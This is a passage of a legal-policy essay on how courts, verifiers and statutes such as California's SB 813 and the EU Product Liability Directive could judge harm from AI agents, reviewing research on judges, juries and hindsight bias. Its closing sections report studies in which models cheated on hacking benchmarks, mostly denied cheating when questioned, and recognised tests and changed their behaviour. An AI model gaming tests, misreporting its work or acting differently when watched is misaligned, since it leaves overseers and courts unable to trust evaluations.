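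The bill stalled in 2025, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. The presumption then disappeared from the text, as the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A later draft would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but McNerney removed the commission too in August 2026. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts already treat compliance with industry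 standards in much the same way. The wording mentions the fact of the audit but not its findings, so a developer trying to prove what the auditor concluded could still face the hearsay objection that kept outside reviews from the jury in *Musk v. Altman*.

Other legislatures have also been cautious. Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 that only orders a study of verification organisations, due by 1 November, though Fathom (2026) called it a landmark. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. Citizen Portal reports that a witness told Ohio legislators a draft bill would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court. In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on licensed verifiers. As of early December 2026, no US state appears to have made a private verifier's certificate a defence or a presumption of reasonable care in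 a negligence case.

### Judging the verifier instead

Suppose a state did pass such a presumption, one that took real proof to overcome, and the company in the bank case held a certificate. The account holders' expert could testify that the verifier's tests were too short and never connected the agent to anything like a real bank. This would be the same testimony as before, but about a different organisation, and the jury would need the same technical knowledge to assess it. The verifier's licence would show that the verifier was generally competent, but not that it had done good work on this agent.

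The parties could also dispute what the certificate covered. Ball himself notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. If the verifier examined the agent in March and the company gave it a new browsing tool in April, someone would have to tell the court whether the new tool made the break-ins possible. The early version of SB 813 would have reduced this problem by making verifiers state in advance which technical changes required a new certificate. A jury could then have compared the April update with a written rule.

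A third dispute might be about honesty. If the company's engineers had written a memo estimating a 2 percent risk of break-ins and the company withheld it from the verifier, jurors could understand the deception without technical training. They might still need an expert to say whether a competent verifier who read the memo would have refused the certificate.

Ball's exception for gross negligence would bring the technical judgment back to the courts. Claimants who could not sue for ordinary negligence would allege gross negligence instead. A court cannot decide whether a company fell far below reasonable care without first deciding roughly what reasonable care required.

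European courts have already had to judge a private certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that certified its quality controls. The company collapsed in 2010, and women with its implants sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. German courts rejected one woman's claim, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

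A legislature can end this regress by forbidding courts to question the approval. Congress did so for the riskiest medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a heart catheter that had burst inside him, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. In an earlier case about bone screws, the Court had also barred patients from suing over lies told to the FDA to get a device onto the market, leaving the agency to punish any fraud.

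That arrangement depends on trusting the FDA, which spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each application of the kind in *Riegel*. AI verifiers have not earned similar trust. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), four industry groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The groups opposed a bill to register auditors, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Six developers have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, but a court would still need to know much more about those auditors before relying on their conclusions without question.

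Certificates could still make trials easier. A jury could compare the company's conduct with standards that the verifier wrote before the accident, so hindsight could not have shaped them. Most people would also find it easier to decide which version the certificate covered, or which memo the company withheld, than how well an evaluation predicts behaviour. A court could get most of these advantages without immunity by admitting the verifier's standards and findings as evidence and letting the other side challenge them.

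### Courts review technical bodies anyway

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that if a verifier writes good standards, a company can already argue that it met its duty by complying with them. If the standards are poor, they said, injured people should be free to prove it. A reader of Hyperdimensional made the related objection to Ball that denying a claim does not make the loss disappear. Under a liability shield, the injured person would bear the loss, despite having been able to do much less than the developer to prevent it.

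Having a public body set the standards would not keep judges out either, because people can usually ask a court to review its decisions. In 1981 the US road safety regulator cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, and the regulator doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set the decision aside because the regulator had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges did not need to know how to design an airbag to see that the regulator had ignored an obvious option.

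In another case that year, about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to be most deferential when a regulator makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges who review a technical body therefore mostly check whether it considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. That is easier than deciding what the right standard is, and generalist judges do it regularly. The reply is right that courts can't be removed altogether, but it also supports part of Ball's case, because a technical body can leave judges with an easier question.

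Even if such a review upheld the state's standard for testing agents, a court in the bank case would still have to determine whether the company met that standard and whether the missing tests caused the loss.

### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who would apply strict liability to frontier AI, argues in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk that negligence cases will miss much of the danger. Courts in those cases tend to ask whether the developer omitted some specific precaution. But nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution experts can name and still impose a serious risk on others simply by releasing the model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful, so it would have a reason to look for better precautions or delay the release.

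The earlier figures show how this would take the technical question away from the court. The company's agent had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and $2 million of extra tests would have cut the chance to 0.6 percent. The tests would lower the damages the company should expect to pay from $10 million to $6 million, so it saves $2 million after paying for them. If its engineers have good reason to think the original risk is only 0.25 percent, the tests would save just $1 million in damages, which is less than they cost, and the company will skip them. It pays for any break-in either way, so a jury never has to choose between an expert who says 0.25 percent and one who says 2.5 percent.

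Strict liability might also make developers more willing to investigate risks, because an engineer's memo about break-ins is less useful to a claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The incentive fails if the company can't pay the damages. A company with only $100 million in assets would save at most 0.4 percent of that, or $400,000, by running the tests, so it would not spend $2 million on them. Weil proposes requiring insurance and letting courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the claimant's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had risked a disaster too large to insure. Punitive damages would again require expert evidence, and on a harder question, because the jury would have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that had not happened. Musk's lawyers failed to get estimates of this kind, about extinction risk, before a jury.

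A US judge would also have to accept that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. That would take expert evidence too, but an appeals court could decide the question for a whole state, whereas a negligence trial decides only whether one company was careless. Even then, the account holders might not benefit, because the doctrine mainly covers physical harm and they lost only money.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make a developer liable to injured people who were not users if its AI did something that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong if a person did it. If the claim required a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it unless the developer rebutted the presumption. Jurors know how to judge a person who breaks into a stranger's bank account, so if an AI did the same,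 they could decide much of the case without hearing about evaluations. The bill was before a state senate committee in June 2025.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and the other five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there normally can't enforce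 the directive directly against a private company. Judges have to apply the old national rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as they can.

The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the account holders could not use it to recover their stolen money. Suppose the agent also deleted the family photographs from their computers.

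Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test reports and the agent's logs, once the account holders have shown that their claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The company can seek evidence from the claimants in the same way. American litigants already have similar powers, but this is a considerable change in much of Europe.

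The court can also require the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, which may mean summarizing it rather than just handing over files. That would help a family faced with millions of lines of logs. But the company's staff would probably write the summary, and the family would need a specialist to identify what it left out.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes the presumption for complex cases as the most significant. It applies when the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and can show that the defect or the link is likely. DataGuidance notes that a claimant in an AI case does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult.

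| Situation | What the court presumes | What may still need an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Whether the missing material was relevant |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Whether the agent broke the rule |
| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | A defect | Whether the agent malfunctioned or followed the user's instructions |
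| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | What damage the defect typically does |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Whether it is likely |

The last presumption will probably help claimants more in some countries than in others. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so a claimant's task is much easier if they only have to show that it is likely. Irish civil claimants already need to show only that their case is more likely than not, so an Irish judge might find that a claimant who qualifies for the presumption hardly needs it. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier to establish that proof is difficult, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

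### What the company's experts would say

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the case of the photographs, it might call an expert to testify that another program deleted them, or that the user had told the agent to free up space on every computer it could reach. The court would then have to follow the expert's explanation of the logs. Strict liability removes the question of whether the company was careful, but the question of causation can be just as technical.

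The company also has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is stricter than the test in negligence, where the company can win by showing that a reasonable developer would not have found the defect. A published method that would have found it could defeat the defence, even if the method was obscure and no developer used it. The experts would therefore argue about the limits of AI testing across the whole field. Some countries don't allow the defence, and Finland intends to keep excluding it.

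French and German judges would normally appoint their own expert for these questions. The new rules change what that expert has to report on, and they may let a claimant win even when the expert cannot reach a firm conclusion. They do not make the court any better at resolving the uncertainty.

### Criminal charges

These methods work less well if a legislature creates the offence that Slabe proposes or the one Australia is considering. Legislatures do make some conduct, such as selling contaminated food, criminal without proof of fault, but mostly for regulatory offences with modest penalties. Under an AI offence of that kind, courts would convict even a company that had done everything right. It would also remove the examination of the company's safeguards that Slabe wants the trial to provide.

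The presumptions in Article 10 would be harder still to transfer. The US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. So if the technology was too complex for the prosecutor to prove that a model caused a death, a judge could not tell jurors to presume that it did. The European Court of Human Rights, however, accepts presumptions against an accused person if they stay within reasonable limits.

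Legislators can instead make the company prove that it was careful. British workplace safety law has done this since 1974. Once prosecutors prove that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer is in the best position to know what it could have done. But the jury still has to decide whether the precautions were good enough, and in an AI case it would need expert evidence to do so.

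A verifier's certificate fits criminal law more easily, because it would help the accused. A legislature could make the certificate a complete defence without weakening the presumption of innocence. Lawmakers would presumably make an exception for companies that had deceived the verifier, and prosecutors might then have to prove the deception beyond reasonable doubt. If prosecutors also had to prove that the deception secured the certificate, the jury would have to be sure that the verifier would have refused if it had known the truth.

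## Whether judges and juries can tell good technical evidence from bad

Ball cited no studies when he wrote that judges and juries are poorly suited to technical decisions, but psychologists and legal scholars have tested parts of that claim since the 1990s. They have quizzed judges about scientific concepts, shown good and bad research to judges and mock jurors, and asked people to judge the same precaution before and after an accident. None of the experiments described here used evidence about AI safety. Most concern medicine, psychology or everyday accidents, so applying them to the bank case takes some guesswork.

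### Judges as gatekeepers

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, asked 400 US state judges, chosen at random to represent state judges nationally, what the Daubert factors meant and how they would apply them. Most wanted the job of screening experts, but only about one in twenty clearly understood what makes a theory testable, and about as few understood error rates. The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without following the science.

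A judge in the bank case would need to understand error rates. Suppose again that the agent breaks into an account once in every thousand runs and that the company stopped testing after 200 runs. The agent would get through all 200 without a break-in 82 percent of the time. A judge who understands error rates will ask the company's expert for that figure. Otherwise, the judge may hear only that the agent had a clean record.

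The survey is 25 years old. The judges also answered without help from lawyers, whereas a judge in a real case reads arguments from both sides and may understand the error rate by the end of the hearing.

In an experiment reported in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida trial judges a description of an expert's psychological research and asked whether they would admit the evidence. Some judges read about a sound study and others about a flawed one, and only some were told that a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Seventeen percent said they would admit the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor its publication made a difference.

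Most of these judges would have kept the expert out, so they were not gullible, but they would have excluded sound research about as readily as bad research. In a claim against an AI developer, excluding sound research would often hurt the claimant most, since it can end the case.

Kovera and McAuliff found that judges with scientific training rated the sound study more highly than other judges did. They were also more critical of one of the three flaws tested, but not of the other two.

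| Flaw | How it might appear in tests of the agent | Did scientific training help judges with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confound (something else changed too) | The company tests the old agent with a web browser and the new one without, then credits its new training method for the fall in break-ins | Yes |
| No control group | The company tests the agent with a new safeguard but never without it | No |
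| Experimenter bias | The person scoring the results knows which version the company hopes to release | No |

The judges' decisions also varied with how far they trusted jurors, cross-examination and opposing experts to deal with weak research.

### Whether the wording of the rule matters

Rule-makers usually respond to poor screening by rewriting the test. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter*, examined whether a new test changes what litigants do. A company sued in a state court can often move the case to a federal court if the claimant lives in another state, and federal courts apply *Daubert*. If companies thought *Daubert* kept out more bad science than *Frye*, they should move more cases out of states that use *Frye*, and they should no longer have that reason to move cases once a state adopts *Daubert*.

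Cheng and Yoon used records from courts including those of Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert* in 1997, and New York, which kept *Frye*. They concluded that a state's choice between the two tests does not matter in tort cases. This supports a theory that *Daubert* had its effect mainly by making judges everywhere more alert to unreliable science.

Their measure reflects what defence lawyers expected, which may differ from what judges did. Later researchers who also studied how often companies moved cases found that adopting *Daubert* did make a difference, so the point is unsettled. Consistent with the survey of judges, researchers who read published rulings found that after *Daubert*, judges examined experts more actively but still relied on general acceptance more than on the newer factors. A judge who can't assess a method can at least ask whether other specialists accept it. In an AI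 case, relying on general acceptance could count against new tests, as it could under *Frye*.

### Mock jurors and flawed research

When a judge lets a weak expert testify, the other side's lawyer is supposed to expose the weakness. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether this works, using a case much like *Joiner*. A worker blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, and each side called an expert who had studied rats. One expert's study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other's had none of these. The researchers had the better study favour the worker in half of the trials and the company in the rest. They played recordings of the trial to 192 American students, who then deliberated in 32 juries of six.

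Every jury heard the lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study, which helped jurors tell the experts apart. After deliberating, these jurors rated the weaker expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6 on average and the better expert's at 5.1. The other jurors' ratings were much closer, at 4.4 and 4.8. Among jurors who hadn't heard about the flaws, deliberation may even have reduced the accuracy of those who dislike demanding thought.

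It is less clear how well the juries did as groups. Salerno and colleagues report that 19 of the 32 juries failed to agree on the verdict that the better study supported, in some cases because they ran out of time. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual answers after deliberating, which on average favoured the right verdict fairly strongly.

The account holders' lawyer should spend more time asking the company's expert how many times the company ran its tests, and less on the expert's fee. But the lawyer first has to notice a weakness in the testing. When other researchers gave attorneys a description of a psychological study, a missing control group had no effect on whether the attorneys would ask the judge to exclude the study. A lawyer can hire a specialist to find the flaws, but the company could afford one more easily than the account holders could.

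Salerno's jurors always heard two experts, so the experiment can't show whether adding a second one helps. The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in 2008 and found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at recognising flawed research. If jurors in the bank case reacted this way, the account holders would suffer more than the company, because the account holders have the burden of proof.

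People may also recognise good research and then not use it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports that 270 jury-eligible Americans could tell weak expert evidence from strong, but that their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference.

Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, found a similar gap. They showed about 360 people short accounts of invented criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research suggesting that the suspect might be innocent. About half had doctorates. Both groups trusted research on about 1,000 people more than research on about 10. Those with doctorates also gave more credit to replications, which repeat an earlier study, and to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many. None of these features of the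 research changed how guilty participants thought the suspect was.

Wiechert and colleagues acknowledge that reading a short summary alone is very different from sitting through a trial. The gap between what jurors think of the research and how they decide the case may also be smaller in a dispute about AI safety. Their participants used the research as background to a question about what a suspect had done. In the bank case, the quality of the testing is close to the question jurors have to answer, and a juror who thinks 200 runs were far too few can hardly leave that out of the verdict.

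### A drawbridge in Duluth

Jurors could understand every test and still judge the company unfairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a harm was more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured this bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, using a precaution much like keeping an attendant on the barge in *Carroll Towing*.

In one study, 76 Stanford students judged whether the city of Duluth needed to pay someone to operate a new drawbridge in winter, when the river usually froze and ships stopped running. If ice or a loose boat jammed under the bridge, the operator could raise it and prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so by Judge Hand's formula the city needed an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

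The students had to estimate that chance from the testimony of six witnesses. The river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years, but had never reached the height of the new bridge. A retired dock inspector said boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, though he couldn't recall the occasions. The students also read a memo in which the city's own disaster planners recommended that the city consider hiring an operator.

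Some students heard this as members of a planning committee, before any flood. The others heard it as jurors, after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told the jurors to consider only what the city knew when it decided.

| What the students knew | Students who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 6 of 25 (24%) |
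| A flood had happened | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| A flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the jurors therefore found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the planners would have made on the same evidence, including the warning memo.

The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Nobody told the mock jurors that the bakery had the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the difference. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that the planners, rather than the jurors, may have been wrong, because people may underestimate dangers they haven't yet seen. Even so, the law requires jurors to judge defendants by what looked reasonable beforehand, and on this evidence they may not do so.

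A developer deciding whether to release an agent is in the planners' position but has many more dangers to consider. Its engineers might have listed forty ways the agent could do harm, while the jurors would focus on the one that happened. On the earlier figures, the extra $2 million of tests was worth buying if the original risk of a mass break-in was above 0.5 percent. A juror who would have put that risk at 0.3 percent before release would have cleared the company, but if hearing about the break-ins raises the juror's estimate to 1 percent, the juror would find the company negligent.

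Hindsight could also raise jurors' estimate of the chance that more testing would have worked, since everyone in court knows which behaviour the testers should have looked for. Psychologists have found that hindsight bias grows with the severity of the outcome, so it would probably be strongest in the cases that matter most. It would also affect settlements, because lawyers bargain according to what they expect a jury to do.

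### When the outcome is real evidence

Jurors may also assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls this outcome bias and distinguishes it from hindsight bias. A juror with outcome bias could accept that the break-ins were very hard to foresee and still blame the company.

But some of what looks like bias is sound reasoning. Suppose a juror starts with no idea whether the original risk was 0.25 percent, as the company's expert says, or 2.5 percent, as the account holders' expert says. A mass break-in is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, raises the chance that the higher figure is right from 50 percent to:

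(0.5 × 2.5) ÷ (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 91%

The juror is therefore right to think the agent was probably more dangerous than the company's expert says, but that doesn't mean the company could have known this before release. An expert could help by giving the jury two estimates of the risk, one based only on what the company could have found out beforehand and one that also counts the break-ins. Courts have given jurors little consistent guidance on this. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* says that courts decide in a "scattershot fashion" what to do with information about outcomes.

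### Judges and specialists under the same test

Rachlinski later studied judges with Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich. In an experiment published in 2001, they gave federal magistrate judges a description of an appeal, told different judges that it had ended in different ways, and asked the judges which result they would have predicted. The judges tended to choose the result they had been given.

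Irrelevant numbers can influence judges too. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much to award for a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

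Judges resist hindsight bias better on some questions. In later experiments, Rachlinski and his colleagues asked about 900 judges whether the police had had good enough grounds for a search. Knowing what the search had found made little difference to the rulings. Judges have detailed precedents on searches, which may protect them from the bias, but they would have almost none on how long to test an AI agent. The economist Kip Viscusi found judges less prone to the bias than jurors. However, a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found it in German judges assessing negligence.

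Specialists also show hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found it in surgeons reviewing operations and doctors assessing a diagnosis. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, safety experts have often blamed hindsight bias for accident reports that teach less than they could. A panel of AI researchers who knew about the break-ins would probably show the same bias.

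A regulator or private verifier that approves an agent before release cannot be biased by an accident that hasn't happened. But its staff might underestimate a danger nobody has seen, as the Duluth planners may have done. To find out who judges best, researchers would have to give the same safety records to judges, jurors, regulators and specialists and compare their answers. The studies described here did not do this. They give some support to Ball's view of the weaknesses of courts, but no evidence that the verifiers he prefers would be more accurate.

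### Reducing hindsight bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In one version of the Duluth trial, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but this had no measurable effect. Earlier researchers had also failed to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers.

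Researchers had some success when they made people state reasons things might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest, but didn't test, a verdict form that would require jurors to write down such reasons. In the bank case, the form could ask jurors to list the other dangers the company faced before release and explain why break-ins deserved more attention.

Hiding the outcome should work better still. A court could ask one jury to judge the precautions before anyone mentioned the accident, but the jurors would guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong. Hiding the outcome from an expert would be easier. The judge could give a neutral specialist the company's test plan along with the plans for several other agents, without revealing which agent had done harm. After a famous incident, though, it might be hard to find a specialist who couldn't guess which agent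 it was.

A developer can help itself by making a dated record, before release, of which dangers it considered, how likely it thought each one was and why it stopped testing. The date shows that the estimates were made without hindsight. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a claimant can use the record too.

### What the reference manual teaches judges about AI

Teaching judges more science would disrupt the courts less than any of these changes. Judges' main science textbook in the US is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), with a foreword by Justice Elena Kagan. The Federal Judicial Center sends printed copies to federal judges. The manual's new AI chapter is about 80 pages long, according to the contents list published by the legal blogger Bexis.

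Baker and Hobart, two law professors at Syracuse University, wrote that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They say they want to help judges ask good questions rather than turn them into experts. Many of their questions concern AI output that a party offers as evidence, such as a facial recognition match, or AI tools that a judge might use in setting bail. They also intend the chapter to help with lawsuits over AI products, and several of its points would be useful in the bank case.

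One problem is leakage. If a model has already seen the test material during training, it will score better on the test than on anything new. A judge who had read this could ask whether the agent had been trained on the company's imitation bank, or something very like it. Baker and Hobart also warn that test results may not match results in use, and that a system's reliability can change after release. They suggest that a court look at how a system performed at the moment in dispute as well as in its original tests.

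The chapter explains testing mainly as a check on accuracy. Developers hold back some of their data, then check how often the trained model is right about it. This suits a program that sorts photographs of lions and tigers, one of the chapter's examples. It is a weaker guide to testing an agent for misconduct, where the tester has to decide what counts as misconduct and the agent may recognise the test.

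Baker and Hobart also say that a court might compare a system with current best practice. In the bank case, the two sides' experts would probably disagree about what best practice was. The chapter gives a judge better questions to ask about a developer's tests, but the judge would still need an expert to say whether 200 runs were enough. Baker and Hobart expect that courts may need such testimony. They predicted that the field would change before the manual was printed, and their account of chatbots relies heavily on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023.

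Reading a chapter is unlikely to help judges more than scientific training did in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, where training helped them recognize only one of three flaws.

### The withdrawn climate chapter

Guidance for judges is useful only if both sides accept it as fair, and the new manual's fairness was disputed within weeks. The manual originally included a chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton. Part of it covered attribution, the methods scientists use to estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular heat wave or storm. Cities and states that sue oil companies need such evidence.

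In *Judicial Science Manual Under Fire*, Goldberg and Appel (2026) set out the case against the chapter's authors, Wentz and Horton. Wentz works at a Columbia University centre that has supported the lawsuits, and Horton collaborates with it. In the chapter, they acknowledged help from Michael Burger, who works at the same centre and is also a lawyer with a firm that has brought more than two dozen climate cases. According to Goldberg and Appel, much of the text came from an article that Wentz and Horton had written with him. Goldberg and Appel are also partisans of a sort, since their firm is known for defending companies.

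On 29 January 2026, 27 state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies to withdraw the chapter, objecting that it presented disputed methods as settled science. Eight days later Judge Robin Rosenberg, the centre's director, told them that the centre had removed it. The National Academies refused to disown it. In April 2026 the chapter was still on their website and in the printed copies that judges had already received, so whether a judge using this edition sees the chapter could depend on which copy they consult.

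Neither the authors' connections nor the chapter's removal proves that the chapter was wrong. But lawyers could question a member of the breast implant panel about contacts with a manufacturer, and they can't cross-examine a manual. If a judge relies on a chapter without saying so, the losing side has no chance to raise its authors' connections.

A chapter on AI safety testing could easily cause the same dispute. Developers would object to an author who had campaigned for strict regulation, and claimants would object to one who had worked for a developer. Goldberg and Appel argue that the manual should keep to its older role of explaining methods and leave disputed conclusions to the parties. That role would suit AI safety fairly well. A chapter could show judges how to calculate the chance that 200 runs will miss a rare fault, and neither side could easily call the arithmetic partisan. It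 would be much harder to find an author whom both sides trusted to say whether developers test their agents enough.

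## Whether AI safety testing can support an expert opinion

In the bank case, experts on both sides would have to rely on evaluations, red-teaming and alignment methods, most of which are only a few years old. The *Daubert* factors and their English counterparts raise similar questions about each method: whether it is testable, how often it errs, and whether it has standards, outside checks and general acceptance. AI safety testing does well on some of these questions and badly on others, and whether it can support an opinion depends heavily on what the expert wants to conclude from it.

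### What an evaluation score measures

Anyone with the model, the tasks and the scoring rules can repeat an evaluation, so the method is testable. It is harder to tell whether the score measures what its name suggests. In 2025 Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and his colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. An expert who cites one of the others may be unable to tell the court whether a difference of a few points is due to chance.

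*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a more basic problem with a benchmark of hacking skill, which is that models often succeeded by cheating. Kouremetis gave 22 leading models 23 tasks, each of which was to retrieve a hidden piece of text by hacking. The models produced the text 41.5 percent of the time on average, but in 37.1 percent of these successes the model had cheated, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test system's own files. Excluding those cases, the average success rate was 26.1 percent.

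Earlier audits of such tests had found far less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3 percent of its logs, and another study in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted cheating differently, so all three figures could be right. Still, a judge who asked how often such tests give a false result could have heard answers that differed by a factor of about 100. The rate also depends on the instructions. When Kouremetis forbade cheating and warned of the consequences, the rate fell from 33 percent to 8.5 percent overall but rose in four of the models.

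An expert who relies on a score should have read the logs behind it. Questioning the model afterwards is a poor substitute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked five of them for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Evaluations give their strongest evidence when the model does what the tester is looking for. One logged run in which the agent breaks into an imitation bank proves that it can. Specialists broadly accept that a run without a break-in proves much less. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

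Existing standards are general. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for rigorous and reproducible evaluations by developers, but does not specify how many times to run an agent against an imitation bank. An expert could use the code to criticise a company that kept no usable records of its tests, but the expert would need some other basis for saying that 200 runs were too few.

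### One success and repeated success

A single average can also hide how consistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a family counted as passed only if the model answered every variant correctly on every try, the same five passed 85.8 percent of families on average, failing about one in seven.

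An expert should not present these figures as everyday error rates, because the researchers started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. They also measured correct answers rather than safe conduct. But consistency matters at least as much for safe conduct as for correct answers. If an agent stays within its limits in 97 percent of tasks and its lapses are independent, it has only a 54 percent chance of completing 20 tasks in a row without a lapse.

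Two very different agents could both average 97 percent. One might always misbehave on the same three tasks in every hundred, which the company could have found and blocked. The other might misbehave occasionally on any task, so only a general safeguard, such as human approval for every login, would have helped. An expert can tell them apart by running each task many times, but not from a report that gives only the average.

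### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Developers now try to measure how often this happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's results for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had automated reviewers look for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43 percent of the test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models.

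cheema complains that the company's report hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A court would need that estimate. If the model recognises a test and behaves exactly as it would have anyway, the result is still good evidence. If recognition makes the model more careful, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Besides making a test more realistic, researchers can suppress the signs inside a model that it recognises it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. An outside expert usually can't do this without the developer's help.

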